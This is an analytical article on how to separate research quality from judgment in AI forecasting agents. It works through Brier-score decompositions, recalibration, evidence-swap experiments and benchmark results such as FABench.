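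Part of the gap between the two kinds of answer is unfair to the models, because the calculation and the correct answers both use the benchmark's own labels for each paper, whereas the models see only abstracts and have to sort the papers themselves. People don't always agree with the labels. In a sample of 100 papers, one researcher's directions overlapped with Qwen's labels for 78%, and another researcher's did for 63%. A model could therefore classify the papers sensibly and still get the wrong answer. But this affects all four models, so it explains the differences between them less well.

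Wu and colleagues also ran something close to a replay, in which they gave each model its own finished search history and asked only for a new final answer. On past trends, Sol scored 73.2% and 73.5% in two such attempts, about the same as the 72.6% it averaged over complete runs. The history still contained Sol's visible notes, so this doesn't show how Sol would do with the papers alone. An extra round of thinking didn't help much either. When Sol had to reconsider its forecast, it submitted exactly the same probabilities every time.

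Exchanging search histories made three of the four models' forecasts less accurate, and the repeated answers also help show whether those drops are larger than noise. On future comparisons, Sol scored 33.0% with the exchanged history and 38.9% and 34.8% in two attempts with its own. The drop of about 4 points from its average is no larger than the difference between those two attempts. Qwen's drop was clearer, from 34.8% and 31.1% with its own history to 24.8% with the exchanged one.

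The agents had searched differently for the two tasks. When Sol was forecasting a trend, 70% of its search results came from the latest six months, compared with 51% when it was looking back. An agent's purpose therefore shapes the evidence it collects, and a dossier written for a different purpose may be less useful to it. Swapping the dossiers hurt Sol's accuracy more on past trends than on forecasts. Its accuracy on past trends fell by nearly 6 points when it had to rely on the search it had done for a forecast.

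### A written belief after every search

Some systems tie research and judgment together on purpose. At every step, Murphy's forecaster, which runs mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, records a provisional probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model produces this record in the same output as its next action, so each search follows from a stated view. Each run has up to ten steps, and the system averages five independent runs.

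One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found that President Trump had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and went up to 65%. After several inconclusive searches, it looked up how WorldAtlas makes its maps and found that they are fixed images, which take time to replace. It submitted 28%, and the name did not appear in time. The other four runs never searched for how the maps were made, and the average forecast across all five runs was 57%.

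Murphy tested the parts of the system on 400 questions from ForecastBench, half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and half from datasets such as stock prices and temperatures. The forecaster did not see market prices in these tests. The figures are changes in the Brier Index from a starting value of 69.4, and a higher index is better.

| Change to the forecaster | All questions | Market questions | Dataset questions |
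|---|---|---|---|
| No written belief | −3.0 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Five searches at once, then one answer | −3.8 | +1.7 (not significant) | −9.2 |
| No web search | −4.6 | −8.4 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| No search or other tools | −5.6 | −9.2 | −2.0 |
| Medium instead of high thinking | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |

On market questions, removing web search did more than three times as much damage as removing the written belief, but on dataset questions, removing search made no significant difference. Murphy's conclusion that the belief matters almost as much as search holds for the average across all questions, but not for either type alone.

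The average loss from searching all at once instead of step by step came entirely from dataset questions, on which the all-at-once version did worse than a model with no search and no tools. Missing evidence can't explain this. Web pages may have distracted the model from the numbers. Murphy noticed this problem on temperature questions, for which the full system uses a statistical model instead of the language model.

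On market questions, which are more like those in the April experiment, a single answer from five simultaneous searches did at least as well as ten steps with a written belief. Searching step by step without a written belief scored 74.6, against 78.7 for the single answer. A long, untidy record of searches may be harder to use than a compact set of results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's April scores fit this pattern, since they were nearly equal with its own research and with the dossiers. They don't show whether Opus, which did much worse with the dossiers, can also make good use of evidence it reads all at once.

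A smaller test on 113 Metaculus questions points the other way but is inconclusive. The full system had a Brier score of 0.136, the single-answer version 0.144 and the version without a written belief 0.146. The 95% interval for the full system's score ran from 0.10 to 0.18, which includes both of the other scores.

Removing the belief could hurt research or judgment, since its list of open questions may lead to better searches and its list of evidence may lead to a better final probability. To find out which skill is affected, an experimenter could save the evidence from runs with and without the belief and have one model forecast from each set in the same way.

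### Training search and forecasting together

Developers can also train both skills at once, by letting a model search and then rewarding it according to the accuracy of its final forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes such a system, distinguishes between forecasting well from the evidence an agent has acquired and acquiring better evidence. For the Brier score, the distinction has an exact form. Let p be the agent's forecast, h the probability that an ideal reader would draw from the evidence the agent collected, and c the probability that the same reader would draw from everything in the corpus. Then, on average over many questions:

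E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − h)²] + E[(h − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)]

The first term on the right is the penalty for poor judgment, the second is the penalty for incomplete research, and the third is the uncertainty that no agent could remove with that corpus. Nobody can observe h or c for a real question, so the formula can't be used for measurement, but it explains why a single reward can improve both skills and why a better score doesn't show which of them improved.

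Earlier training methods mostly kept the evidence fixed. Mantic trained its forecasting model on stored research. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that trained with up to five extracts from news articles in its prompt, so it learned to use evidence but not to look for it. *FutureWorld* (2026) included search in training. It treats an agent's queries as actions to reward or discourage, and the pages they return as part of the environment. The reward is the negative squared error.

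In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) give the most detail on what such training changes. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. The model had up to ten turns and three web searches, and it could read pages and look up financial data. They hid the market price in training and in the main test. A forecast earned a reward of 1 minus its squared error. Failing to answer earned 0.55, slightly less than a 65% forecast earned when the event didn't happen.

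The trained model scored 0.254, which Afifi and colleagues present as a win over four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the test showed no useful forecasting ability in any of the five. The questions were hard by design, since Afifi and colleagues used only those whose market price had been between 10% and 90%. Still, the market scored 0.189, so the outcomes were partly predictable.

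Training reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.185 to 0.128. The share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues' other training runs do not support their conclusion that the model "learns to forecast by learning to search".

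| Training and test condition | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no market price | 0.185 | 0.128 | 31% |
| No search, no market price | 0.170 | 0.103 | 39% |
| Market price visible | 0.099 | 0.065 | 34% |

Calibration improved at least as much when the model could not search. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning to state more suitable probabilities, which is part of judgment. The drop in search attempts is also weak evidence of better research, because the untrained model averaged 3.8 attempts with a limit of three, so it often attempted more searches than it was allowed.

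The trained model's research could still go badly wrong. In June 2026, it had to forecast whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign and listed the result of that election as unknown. Its estimate had fallen to 8% when its last search happened to return an April 2026 article about ongoing negotiations. The model raised its estimate to 75%, then submitted 20% because the talks were going through intermediaries and the question required Trump to attend in person. No meeting took place. The final judgment was sound, but most of the research was wasted because the model had the date wrong.

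Afifi and colleagues did not swap search results between the two versions of the model, before and after training. If the untrained version forecast better from the trained version's search results than from its own, that would show that training had improved the research.

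## Calibration, discrimination and noise in the score gap

If two forecasters read the evidence equally well but one adds ten points to every probability, that forecaster will get a worse Brier score, and subtracting the ten points would remove the difference. A model that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones has a more serious problem. Calibration and refinement help distinguish these two kinds of error, and Liptay and colleagues report both measures for every model in the April test.

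### The three parts of a Brier score

Liptay and colleagues use the method of Bosse and colleagues, who sort forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

Refinement = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − ō)²

Uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)

For bin k, nₖ is the number of forecasts, fₖ is their average, and oₖ is the share of the bin's questions that resolved yes; ō is the same share across all questions. The calibration term penalizes probabilities that don't match how often events happen. The refinement term, also called resolution or discrimination, rewards sorting questions into groups that resolve yes at different rates. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions.

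The following invented forecaster answers 100 questions, using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes | Observed frequency | Added to calibration | Added to refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0 | 0.0173 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.0045 | 0.0013 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.0080 | 0.0370 |
| All | 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.0125 | 0.0556 |

Uncertainty is 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.1971, so the Brier score is 0.0125 − 0.0556 + 0.1971 = 0.154. Someone who answered 27% every time would have perfect calibration, no refinement and a score of 0.197.

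In Bench to the Future 2, 27.3% of the questions resolved yes, which makes the uncertainty term about 0.198. This term is the same for every model that answered all the questions, so it cancels out in a comparison between two of them.

The formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are identical. *Two extra components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) adds two terms for the variation within bins. These terms must be small in the April results, because the three main parts add up to the printed Brier scores to within about 0.001. Chance also makes observed frequencies differ a little from true ones. With ten bins and 1,417 questions, this should inflate both calibration and refinement by about 0.001.

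### What changed when the models shared evidence

| Model | Calibration, own research | Calibration, shared evidence | Refinement, own research | Refinement, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

Opus's score worsened by 0.022 with the dossiers, of which 0.010 came from calibration and 0.012 from refinement. Missing information in the dossiers could explain the loss of refinement, but it doesn't fully explain the loss of calibration. A forecaster who recognized that a dossier lacked information would give more cautious probabilities, and would lose refinement but stay calibrated. Opus may have failed to recognize what was missing, or the single call and short prompt may have made it worse at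 choosing a probability.

Another possibility is that the dossiers lean toward yes, perhaps because a researcher finds more to write about an event that might happen than about one that won't. A shared cause is plausible because calibration also worsened for GPT-5.4 and Grok, though not for Gemini.

In the earlier study, the models' average forecasts were 8 to 13 percentage points too high. The calibration penalty is at least the square of that average gap, so this bias alone accounted for between 0.006 and 0.016 of their penalties, which totaled 0.013 to 0.026. Some of these models forecast from Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes, so the bias wasn't confined to GPT-5's dossiers.

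When the models were given the same evidence, the gap in refinement between the best and worst fell from 0.034 to 0.013, which suggests that much of the original difference came from research. The dossiers improved Grok's refinement by 0.017 but worsened its calibration by as much, so its Brier score hardly moved and doesn't show either change.

Opus's lead over Gemini changed by 0.024 in the reversal between them, with about 0.014 coming from refinement and 0.010 from calibration. These shares are rough because Liptay and colleagues give no intervals for either part.

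Poor refinement can come from weak research or from misreading good evidence, so comparing refinement with calibration does not separate research from judgment. In the earlier study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini read the same notes, and GPT-5 had the higher refinement, 0.076 against 0.067. Mini was slightly better calibrated, at 0.015 against 0.018.

Extra research can also improve calibration. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had an agent write three to five smaller questions about each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to answer the original ones. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 and its calibration from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The added material included GPT-5's forecasts as well as new facts, so it may have helped Gemini set its probabilities more than distinguish between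 the questions.

### What recalibration would do to the gaps

To recalibrate a model, a researcher compares its past forecasts with the outcomes and fits a rule that converts its stated probabilities into more accurate ones. A common rule is Platt scaling, which works on log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

Changing b raises or lowers all the forecasts. A value of a above 1 makes them more extreme, and a value between 0 and 1 makes them more moderate. For the invented forecaster above, setting a to 2/3 and b to −0.62 turns 10%, 50% and 90% into about 11%, 35% and 70%, which improves the Brier score from 0.154 to 0.142. Refinement stays the same because the rule keeps the questions in the same three groups.

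The researcher has to fit the rule on one set of questions and test it on another, since a rule tested on the questions used to fit it will look better than it is. With about 700 questions in each set, the error from estimating a and b should worsen the score by less than 0.001. But Platt scaling has only two adjustable numbers and can't correct every pattern of error, so subtracting the whole calibration penalty gives a best case.

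| Model | Own research | Own research, perfectly calibrated | Shared evidence | Shared evidence, perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.130 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.163 | 0.143 |

Opus and Gemini would still swap places, but Opus's lead with its own research would shrink from 0.012 to 0.005, and Gemini's lead on the dossiers would shrink from 0.012 to 0.009.

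Recalibration would change the comparison between Gemini and GPT-5.4. On the published scores, GPT-5.4 trails by 0.008 when the models do their own research and by 0.015 when they share evidence, so its weakness seems to be judgment. But about 0.014 of the 0.015 gap comes from calibration. After perfect recalibration, GPT-5.4 would trail by 0.010 with its own research and by only 0.001 with shared evidence, so its weakness would seem to be research.

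A researcher can't assume that every model needs the same correction. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that language models hedge toward 50%, often giving about 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They suspect this hedging comes from training on human feedback, and they use Platt scaling to make the final forecasts more extreme.

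Liptay and colleagues instead describe a sag in the leading agents' calibration curves, which suggests that events happened less often than the agents predicted. Correcting this requires lowering the probabilities, whereas making them more extreme would raise a 70% forecast that should come down.

Liptay and colleagues used several techniques in their stronger forecaster, including recalibration based on past results. That forecaster had a calibration penalty of 0.002 and refinement of 0.081, compared with 0.005 and 0.075 for the Opus agent on the same questions. They warn that its accuracy and calibration may partly reflect overfitting to these questions. The simple average of four runs, two by the Opus agent and one each by the Gemini and GPT-5.4 agents, also had refinement of 0.081. It trailed the stronger forecaster by 0.007, of which about 0.005 was calibration. A recalibrated average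 might therefore nearly match the stronger forecaster, but it would cost only slightly less, at about $1.64 per question instead of $1.68.

A prompt may partly recalibrate a model's forecasts. Removing Gemini's calibration penalty on the dossiers would improve its score from 0.141 to 0.129, the same score it got with the longer prompt. But Gemini 3 Pro still had a calibration penalty of 0.013 with the longer prompt in the earlier study, so the match may be a coincidence.

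### Whether a correctable bias is poor judgment

If judgment means turning evidence into a probability, a model that says 50% when it should say 35% has judged poorly. Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets the uncorrected probability and may act on it, so the reported Brier score is the right measure for that person.

A developer with several hundred resolved questions can easily fit a rule that corrects a model's probabilities, but no such rule will help the model identify an important fact in its notes. So GPT-5.4's calibration penalty of 0.026 on the dossiers matters less to a developer than Opus's lower refinement.

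The correction may not work on other questions. Most of the April questions resolved no, so a rule fitted to them would lower most forecasts. That could make forecasts less accurate on questions where yes and no are equally common. A fixed rule can't replace a model's ability to recognize when events are unlikely.

Scores are therefore worth reporting both before and after recalibration on held-out questions. The recalibrated scores are the better basis for claiming that one model weighs evidence better than another. By that standard, the April results give some support to Gemini's advantage over Opus but almost none to an advantage over GPT-5.4.

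### Stewart and Lusk's seven components

Researchers who study human forecasters have long tried to divide errors more finely. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, start from a skill score, which measures the improvement over always forecasting the average outcome:

skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − ((f̄ − ō)/s_y)²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_f and s_y are their standard deviations, and f̄ is the average forecast. On this scale, Opus's skill was about 0.34 with its own research and 0.23 with the dossiers. Gemini's was about 0.28 and 0.29.

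The two subtracted terms are biases, and the other five components determine the correlation, r. In the simplest version of the model, r is the product of those five. If each were 0.9, r would be only 0.59, so small weaknesses in several components can greatly reduce the correlation.

| Component | What it would mean for a forecasting agent |
|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | How well anyone could predict the event from complete and accurate facts |
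| Fidelity of the information system | How accurately the available pages reflect those facts |
| Reliability of information acquisition | How consistently the agent extracts the same facts from the same sources |
| Match between environment and forecaster | Whether the agent gives each fact the weight it deserves |
| Reliability of information processing | How consistently the agent gives the same probability from the same facts |
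| Conditional bias | Whether its forecasts are too extreme or too cautious |
| Unconditional bias | Whether its forecasts are too high or too low on average |

The correlation part of the model comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which treats the outcome and the forecast as two combinations of the same clues. Multiplying the components assumes that linear rules describe both combinations well. To estimate the components separately, a researcher also has to know which clues the forecaster used and how they interpreted them, which is easier in a laboratory than in a tournament on world events.

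Weather forecasting suits this approach because the clues are measurements. Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, reports that human forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately, agreed closely with one another, and beat an operational forecasting model. Many studies of experts in other fields had found much poorer judgment. The task may explain part of that difference, since even an excellent forecaster will look poor if the events are hard to predict. Kirlik and Strauss, in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, likewise separate human from environmental causes when people use a display to judge uncertain situations.

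Researchers can measure reliability more easily in language models than in people, because a model can repeat a task without remembering its first attempt. The Opus agent's forecasts on 200 difficult questions had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, which reflects differences in both what the agent found and how it judged the findings. To separate the two, an experimenter could save the notes from one run and have Opus forecast from those notes repeatedly. If those forecasts had a standard deviation of 4 points, judgment would account for 16 of the 64 units of variance and research for the other 48.

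Variation between runs makes single forecasts less accurate. On average, the squared error of a single forecast equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.08, that variance is at least 0.0064, so averaging many runs would improve the Brier score on those 200 questions by at least 0.006. Alur and colleagues also found that single runs were unstable and that a plain average was hard to beat. Asking a language model to read all the forecasts and settle on one gave worse results, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

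### The bias–information–noise model

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that needs only forecasts and outcomes. The paper illustrates it with a forecaster who estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the results should say 25%. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. All the variation in these forecasts comes from useful information.

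Now suppose the forecaster hears the results of two tosses and believes both are from this game, but one is from a different game. The forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, so there is no bias, but part of the variation in the forecasts is now noise. The forecaster has the same useful information as before, but the Brier score rises from 0.125 to 0.25, which is worse than the score of about 0.188 from saying 25% every time.

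For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z* that sums up everything relevant, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z is the forecaster's own reading of the signals. With Z* scaled to have a variance of 1:

Bias = average of Z − average of Z*

Information = covariance of Z and Z*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Information ranges from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing useful, to 1, for one who knows everything. An average forecast that is too high or too low suggests bias, and variation unrelated to the outcomes suggests noise.

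Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Some forecasters had received training in probability, some worked in teams, and the top 2% each year became "superforecasters" who worked together. The percentages below are the model's estimates of how much each component reduced the weaker group's Brier score.

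| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

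Less noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals, and more information for only about a sixth. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. Nearly all of the benefit of training came from reducing noise, although the training was meant to reduce bias.

These shares depend on how credit is divided among the three components, because the effect of removing noise depends on how much information a forecaster has. Satopää and colleagues average over all six orders in which the components could change. As with research and judgment, averaging gives a single answer but doesn't remove the interaction.

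The fit is also imperfect. In the last comparison, the three reductions add up to about 0.12, or 46.6% of the weaker group's estimated score. This implies an estimated score of about 0.25, but the actual score was 0.19. The model makes untrained forecasters look worse than they were, so the exact shares should be read with some caution.

The model assumes that Z and Z* follow normal distributions, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that the events are independent and share the same base rate. Its estimates were still reasonable in simulations that moderately violated normality and independence. In a small experiment, Satopää and colleagues had people predict how computer players would behave in a repeated game. They gave some participants more rounds to study, some random errors, and some one-sided errors. The model identified which change each group had received.

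Another assumption is that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they knew, they would correct for both, and a noisy forecaster with information γ and noise δ would make the same pattern of forecasts as a noise-free one with information of:

γ² / (γ + δ)

If γ and δ are both 0.4, the result is 0.2, so the noise halves the value of the information. Perfect recalibration has the same effect as this self-correction. After recalibration, nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether a model lacked information or read it erratically, so Opus's loss of 0.012 in refinement could come from either problem.

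Repeated runs of one language model fit the assumption of interchangeable forecasters better than different people do. An experimenter could run Opus eight times on every question in both April conditions, then use the statistical model to estimate whether the dossiers reduced Opus's information or increased its noise. At 55 cents a forecast, the runs in which Opus does its own research would cost about $6,200.

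*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. Noise reduction may explain why the average of the four runs by Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4 had better refinement than any single run, although the runs also found different evidence.

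Even a precise estimate would not separate research from judgment. In this model, information means the signals a forecaster uses, so an agent has less information whether it never finds a fact or finds it and ignores it. Noise can also come from either irrelevant pages or erratic reasoning. If the estimate showed that Opus had less information with the dossiers, the experimenter would still have to check whether the dossiers contained the facts it did not use.

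## Keeping the forecaster fixed and changing the evidence

A shared-evidence test gives several models one dossier and compares their judgment. The mirror test gives one judging model several bodies of evidence on the same questions, so differences between its scores come from the research. If model j first forecasts from evidence e₁ and then from evidence e₂:

gain from research = S(j, e₁) − S(j, e₂)

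A positive gain means that the Brier score improved with the second body of evidence. The scores fill one row of a crossed design, so the gain applies to one model, and another might gain less from the same evidence. The prompt, the number of steps and the date of the evidence also have to stay the same. Most experiments of this kind change at least one of these along with the research.

### More research for one model

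The sub-question experiment by Bosse and colleagues comes close to keeping the forecaster fixed and changing only the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when they added GPT-5's work on smaller questions to its notes. The extra material helped in 94.4% of 10,000 bootstrap samples. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a two-sided 95% interval would include zero, because excluding zero requires an improvement in 97.5% of samples.

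Seeing GPT-5's probabilities for the smaller questions can leave Gemini with less to judge. Suppose a bill can't pass unless a committee approves it, and GPT-5 gives the committee a 40% chance of approving it. The bill's chance of passing can then be no higher than 40%, and Gemini can work that out without assessing the committee's politics itself. Choosing the smaller questions also takes reasoning, because GPT-5 has to identify what the outcome depends on.

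This help may explain why the whole gain came from calibration rather than refinement. The extra research was also two days newer, which can matter when events move as quickly as they did in the Nigerian strike. An experimenter could separate these effects by collecting both sets of research on the same day and giving Gemini the new findings without GPT-5's probabilities.

The effect is larger when a model can choose its own searches. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, with a stored collection of 7.36 million news articles. The model had to name each outcome without a list of options. When it searched freely on the day before each question resolved, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, double its accuracy when it received only the results of one search on the question's title.

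This comparison changes the number of steps as well as the evidence, so some of the gain may come from extra thinking. A single query is also a weak baseline. In RAP, a fixed search with 20 prepared queries kept most of the benefit of free search on past trends.

Finding the right page matters especially when a model has to name the outcome. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that the forecasting model EF-8B was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, but on only 26% to 33% when the news did not. Differences in question difficulty may account for much of this gap, because journalists are more likely to name the eventual winner in advance when the result is easy to foresee.

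### Eight models with and without search

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues released FABench, which compares each of eight models with itself under four conditions. Its 287 yes-or-no questions ask for forecasts as of July 1, 2026, in nine domains, from finance to weather. AI agents wrote 254 of the questions, and 33 came from Polymarket. Some of the agents could see the outcomes while they wrote, which may have affected the choice of questions. Of all 287 questions, 62% resolved yes.

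In the first condition, the models had no tools. In the second, they could search an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before July 1. In the third, they could search the live web, but another model withheld any page with later information. In the fourth, they could search both the archive and the web. The question prompt was the same in all four conditions. In the conditions with search, each model could make up to 100 tool calls per question, and the search tools blocked prediction markets.

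The scores below use the Brier Index, on which higher is better.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both | Gain with both | Pages read per question with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
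| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Every model did better with every kind of retrieval than without tools. The average gain with both sources was 3.4 points. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from about 0.209 to 0.173, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.202 to 0.181. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the gain, and it held nothing from after the cutoff, so leakage can't explain most of the improvement.

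On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, every model trailed the market without retrieval. With both sources, six of the eight models were between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

Prophet Arena supplied the news and prices in its four contexts, but FABench leaves the research to each model. A model's gain from research therefore depends on what evidence it finds and how well it uses that evidence. Wang and colleagues found that this gain had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages a model read, but only 0.24 with its accuracy without tools. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

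The link between pages read and points gained is weaker with the archive. The calculation that gave 0.83 overall gives 0.88 for the screened web but only about 0.56 for the archive. With the archive, GPT-6 Astra read 0.4 pages per question and gained 3.2 points, while GPT-6 Sol read 3.2 pages and gained 3.0 points. A model can get a good deal of information without opening a page, because each search result shows up to 500 characters of text.

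Kimi K3 also had more room to improve, because its score without tools was about what a forecaster would get by answering 62% every time. The correlation therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would gain as much as Kimi by reading as many pages. To find out, an experimenter could require Opus to read more, or give one judging model the pages each of the two models collected.

A second source did not reliably add useful evidence. Wang and colleagues compared forecasts made with both sources to forecasts made with each source alone. The forecast made with both sources was the best of the three in 32% of cases, the worst in 32%, and in between in 36%. A third run with no new information would produce roughly the same split.

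### Is research a strength of a model family?

FutureSearch's April article credited Opus 4.6 with much better research than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In FABench, Opus 5.5 made the fewest tool calls of the eight models and had one of the smallest gains. The studies differ in too many ways besides the Claude version to show that Claude models had become worse at research.

In April, all the agents ran in FutureSearch's software, with instructions to research the question. They typically read 5 to 20 full pages per run. In FABench, Opus ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, the GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex, and the other five ran in software by Wang and colleagues. The prompt for the archive and web conditions included the warning that "searching for the resolving event will find nothing", which may have led some models to stop early. Differences in software can't fully explain the differences in gain,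 because pages read and gain still have a rank correlation of 0.8 among the five models that used Wang and colleagues' software, although five models is a very small sample.

A small gain from search doesn't necessarily mean the research was poor. Opus 5.5 finished less than one point behind the leader while processing about 55,000 input tokens per question, compared with 968,000 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone who pays per token might prefer the agent that processes fewer.

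Changing only the software a model runs in can affect its accuracy on one kind of question but not another. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in its own software and in Anthropic's, the two versions tied on forecasts 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the version in Anthropic's software scored 0.154, and the version in FutureSearch's scored 0.143 to 0.145. FutureSearch attributes the gap to ordinary differences, such as limits on the number of turns and whether tools run in parallel. The research group Epoch AI lists such versions as separate entries in its chart of the results.

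Instructions can matter as much. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* compares an ordinary search agent with one told to calculate a starting probability from a quantitative model, then look for developments the model leaves out and adjust the odds for each. On Polymarket questions, this procedure improved GPT-5.4's score from 0.134 to 0.123, a gain about as large as Opus's lead over Gemini in April. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.127 with the procedure, better than GPT-5.4 without it.

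The April result is therefore evidence about two model versions in one company's software. Extending it to all Claude and Gemini models would require testing several versions of each, in more than one kind of software, with the same model reading all the evidence they collect.

### When retrieval makes forecasts worse

Research can improve the average score while making forecasts worse on some questions. Wang and colleagues counted a question as failed when the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Retrieval turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. Another 76 questions failed both with and without it.

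Retrieval helped most clearly on the question of whether South Korea's central bank would leave interest rates unchanged in July. The bank raised them. Without tools, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and put the chance of another hold at 60% to 83%. With search, they could find news of a split vote, rising inflation and guidance from the governor, and none put the chance above 30%.

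Extra evidence instead made forecasts worse on the question of whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by September 15. Every model put the chance at 40% or less with only the archive, but four put it between 50% and 75% with web search. Two of those four cited a launch window that had spread on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement by the program's head, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The launch didn't happen in time. The search had found a misleading report, but the models also weighed the evidence badly, because the better source was available to them.

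On another question, accurate evidence misled the models. They had to forecast whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. They found the production schedule for a gold coin, which takes many months to make, and applied it to every Trump coin. Retrieval lowered every model's forecast, but the Mint released a $1 coin on a faster schedule.

With both sources, each model got worse in at least one domain, and the average score on geopolitics fell by 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that coverage of open conflicts consists largely of commentary and rival predictions. Finance had one of the larger average gains, 4.3 points, but also accounted for 7 of the 11 questions on which retrieval misled the models.

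Even the finding that retrieval helps every model may not hold for other dates. Wang and colleagues earlier tested 232 questions as of March 1, with a limit of 20 tool calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without tools, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with web search. But on a separate set of 300 Polymarket questions from March, all three models they tested improved with the archive.

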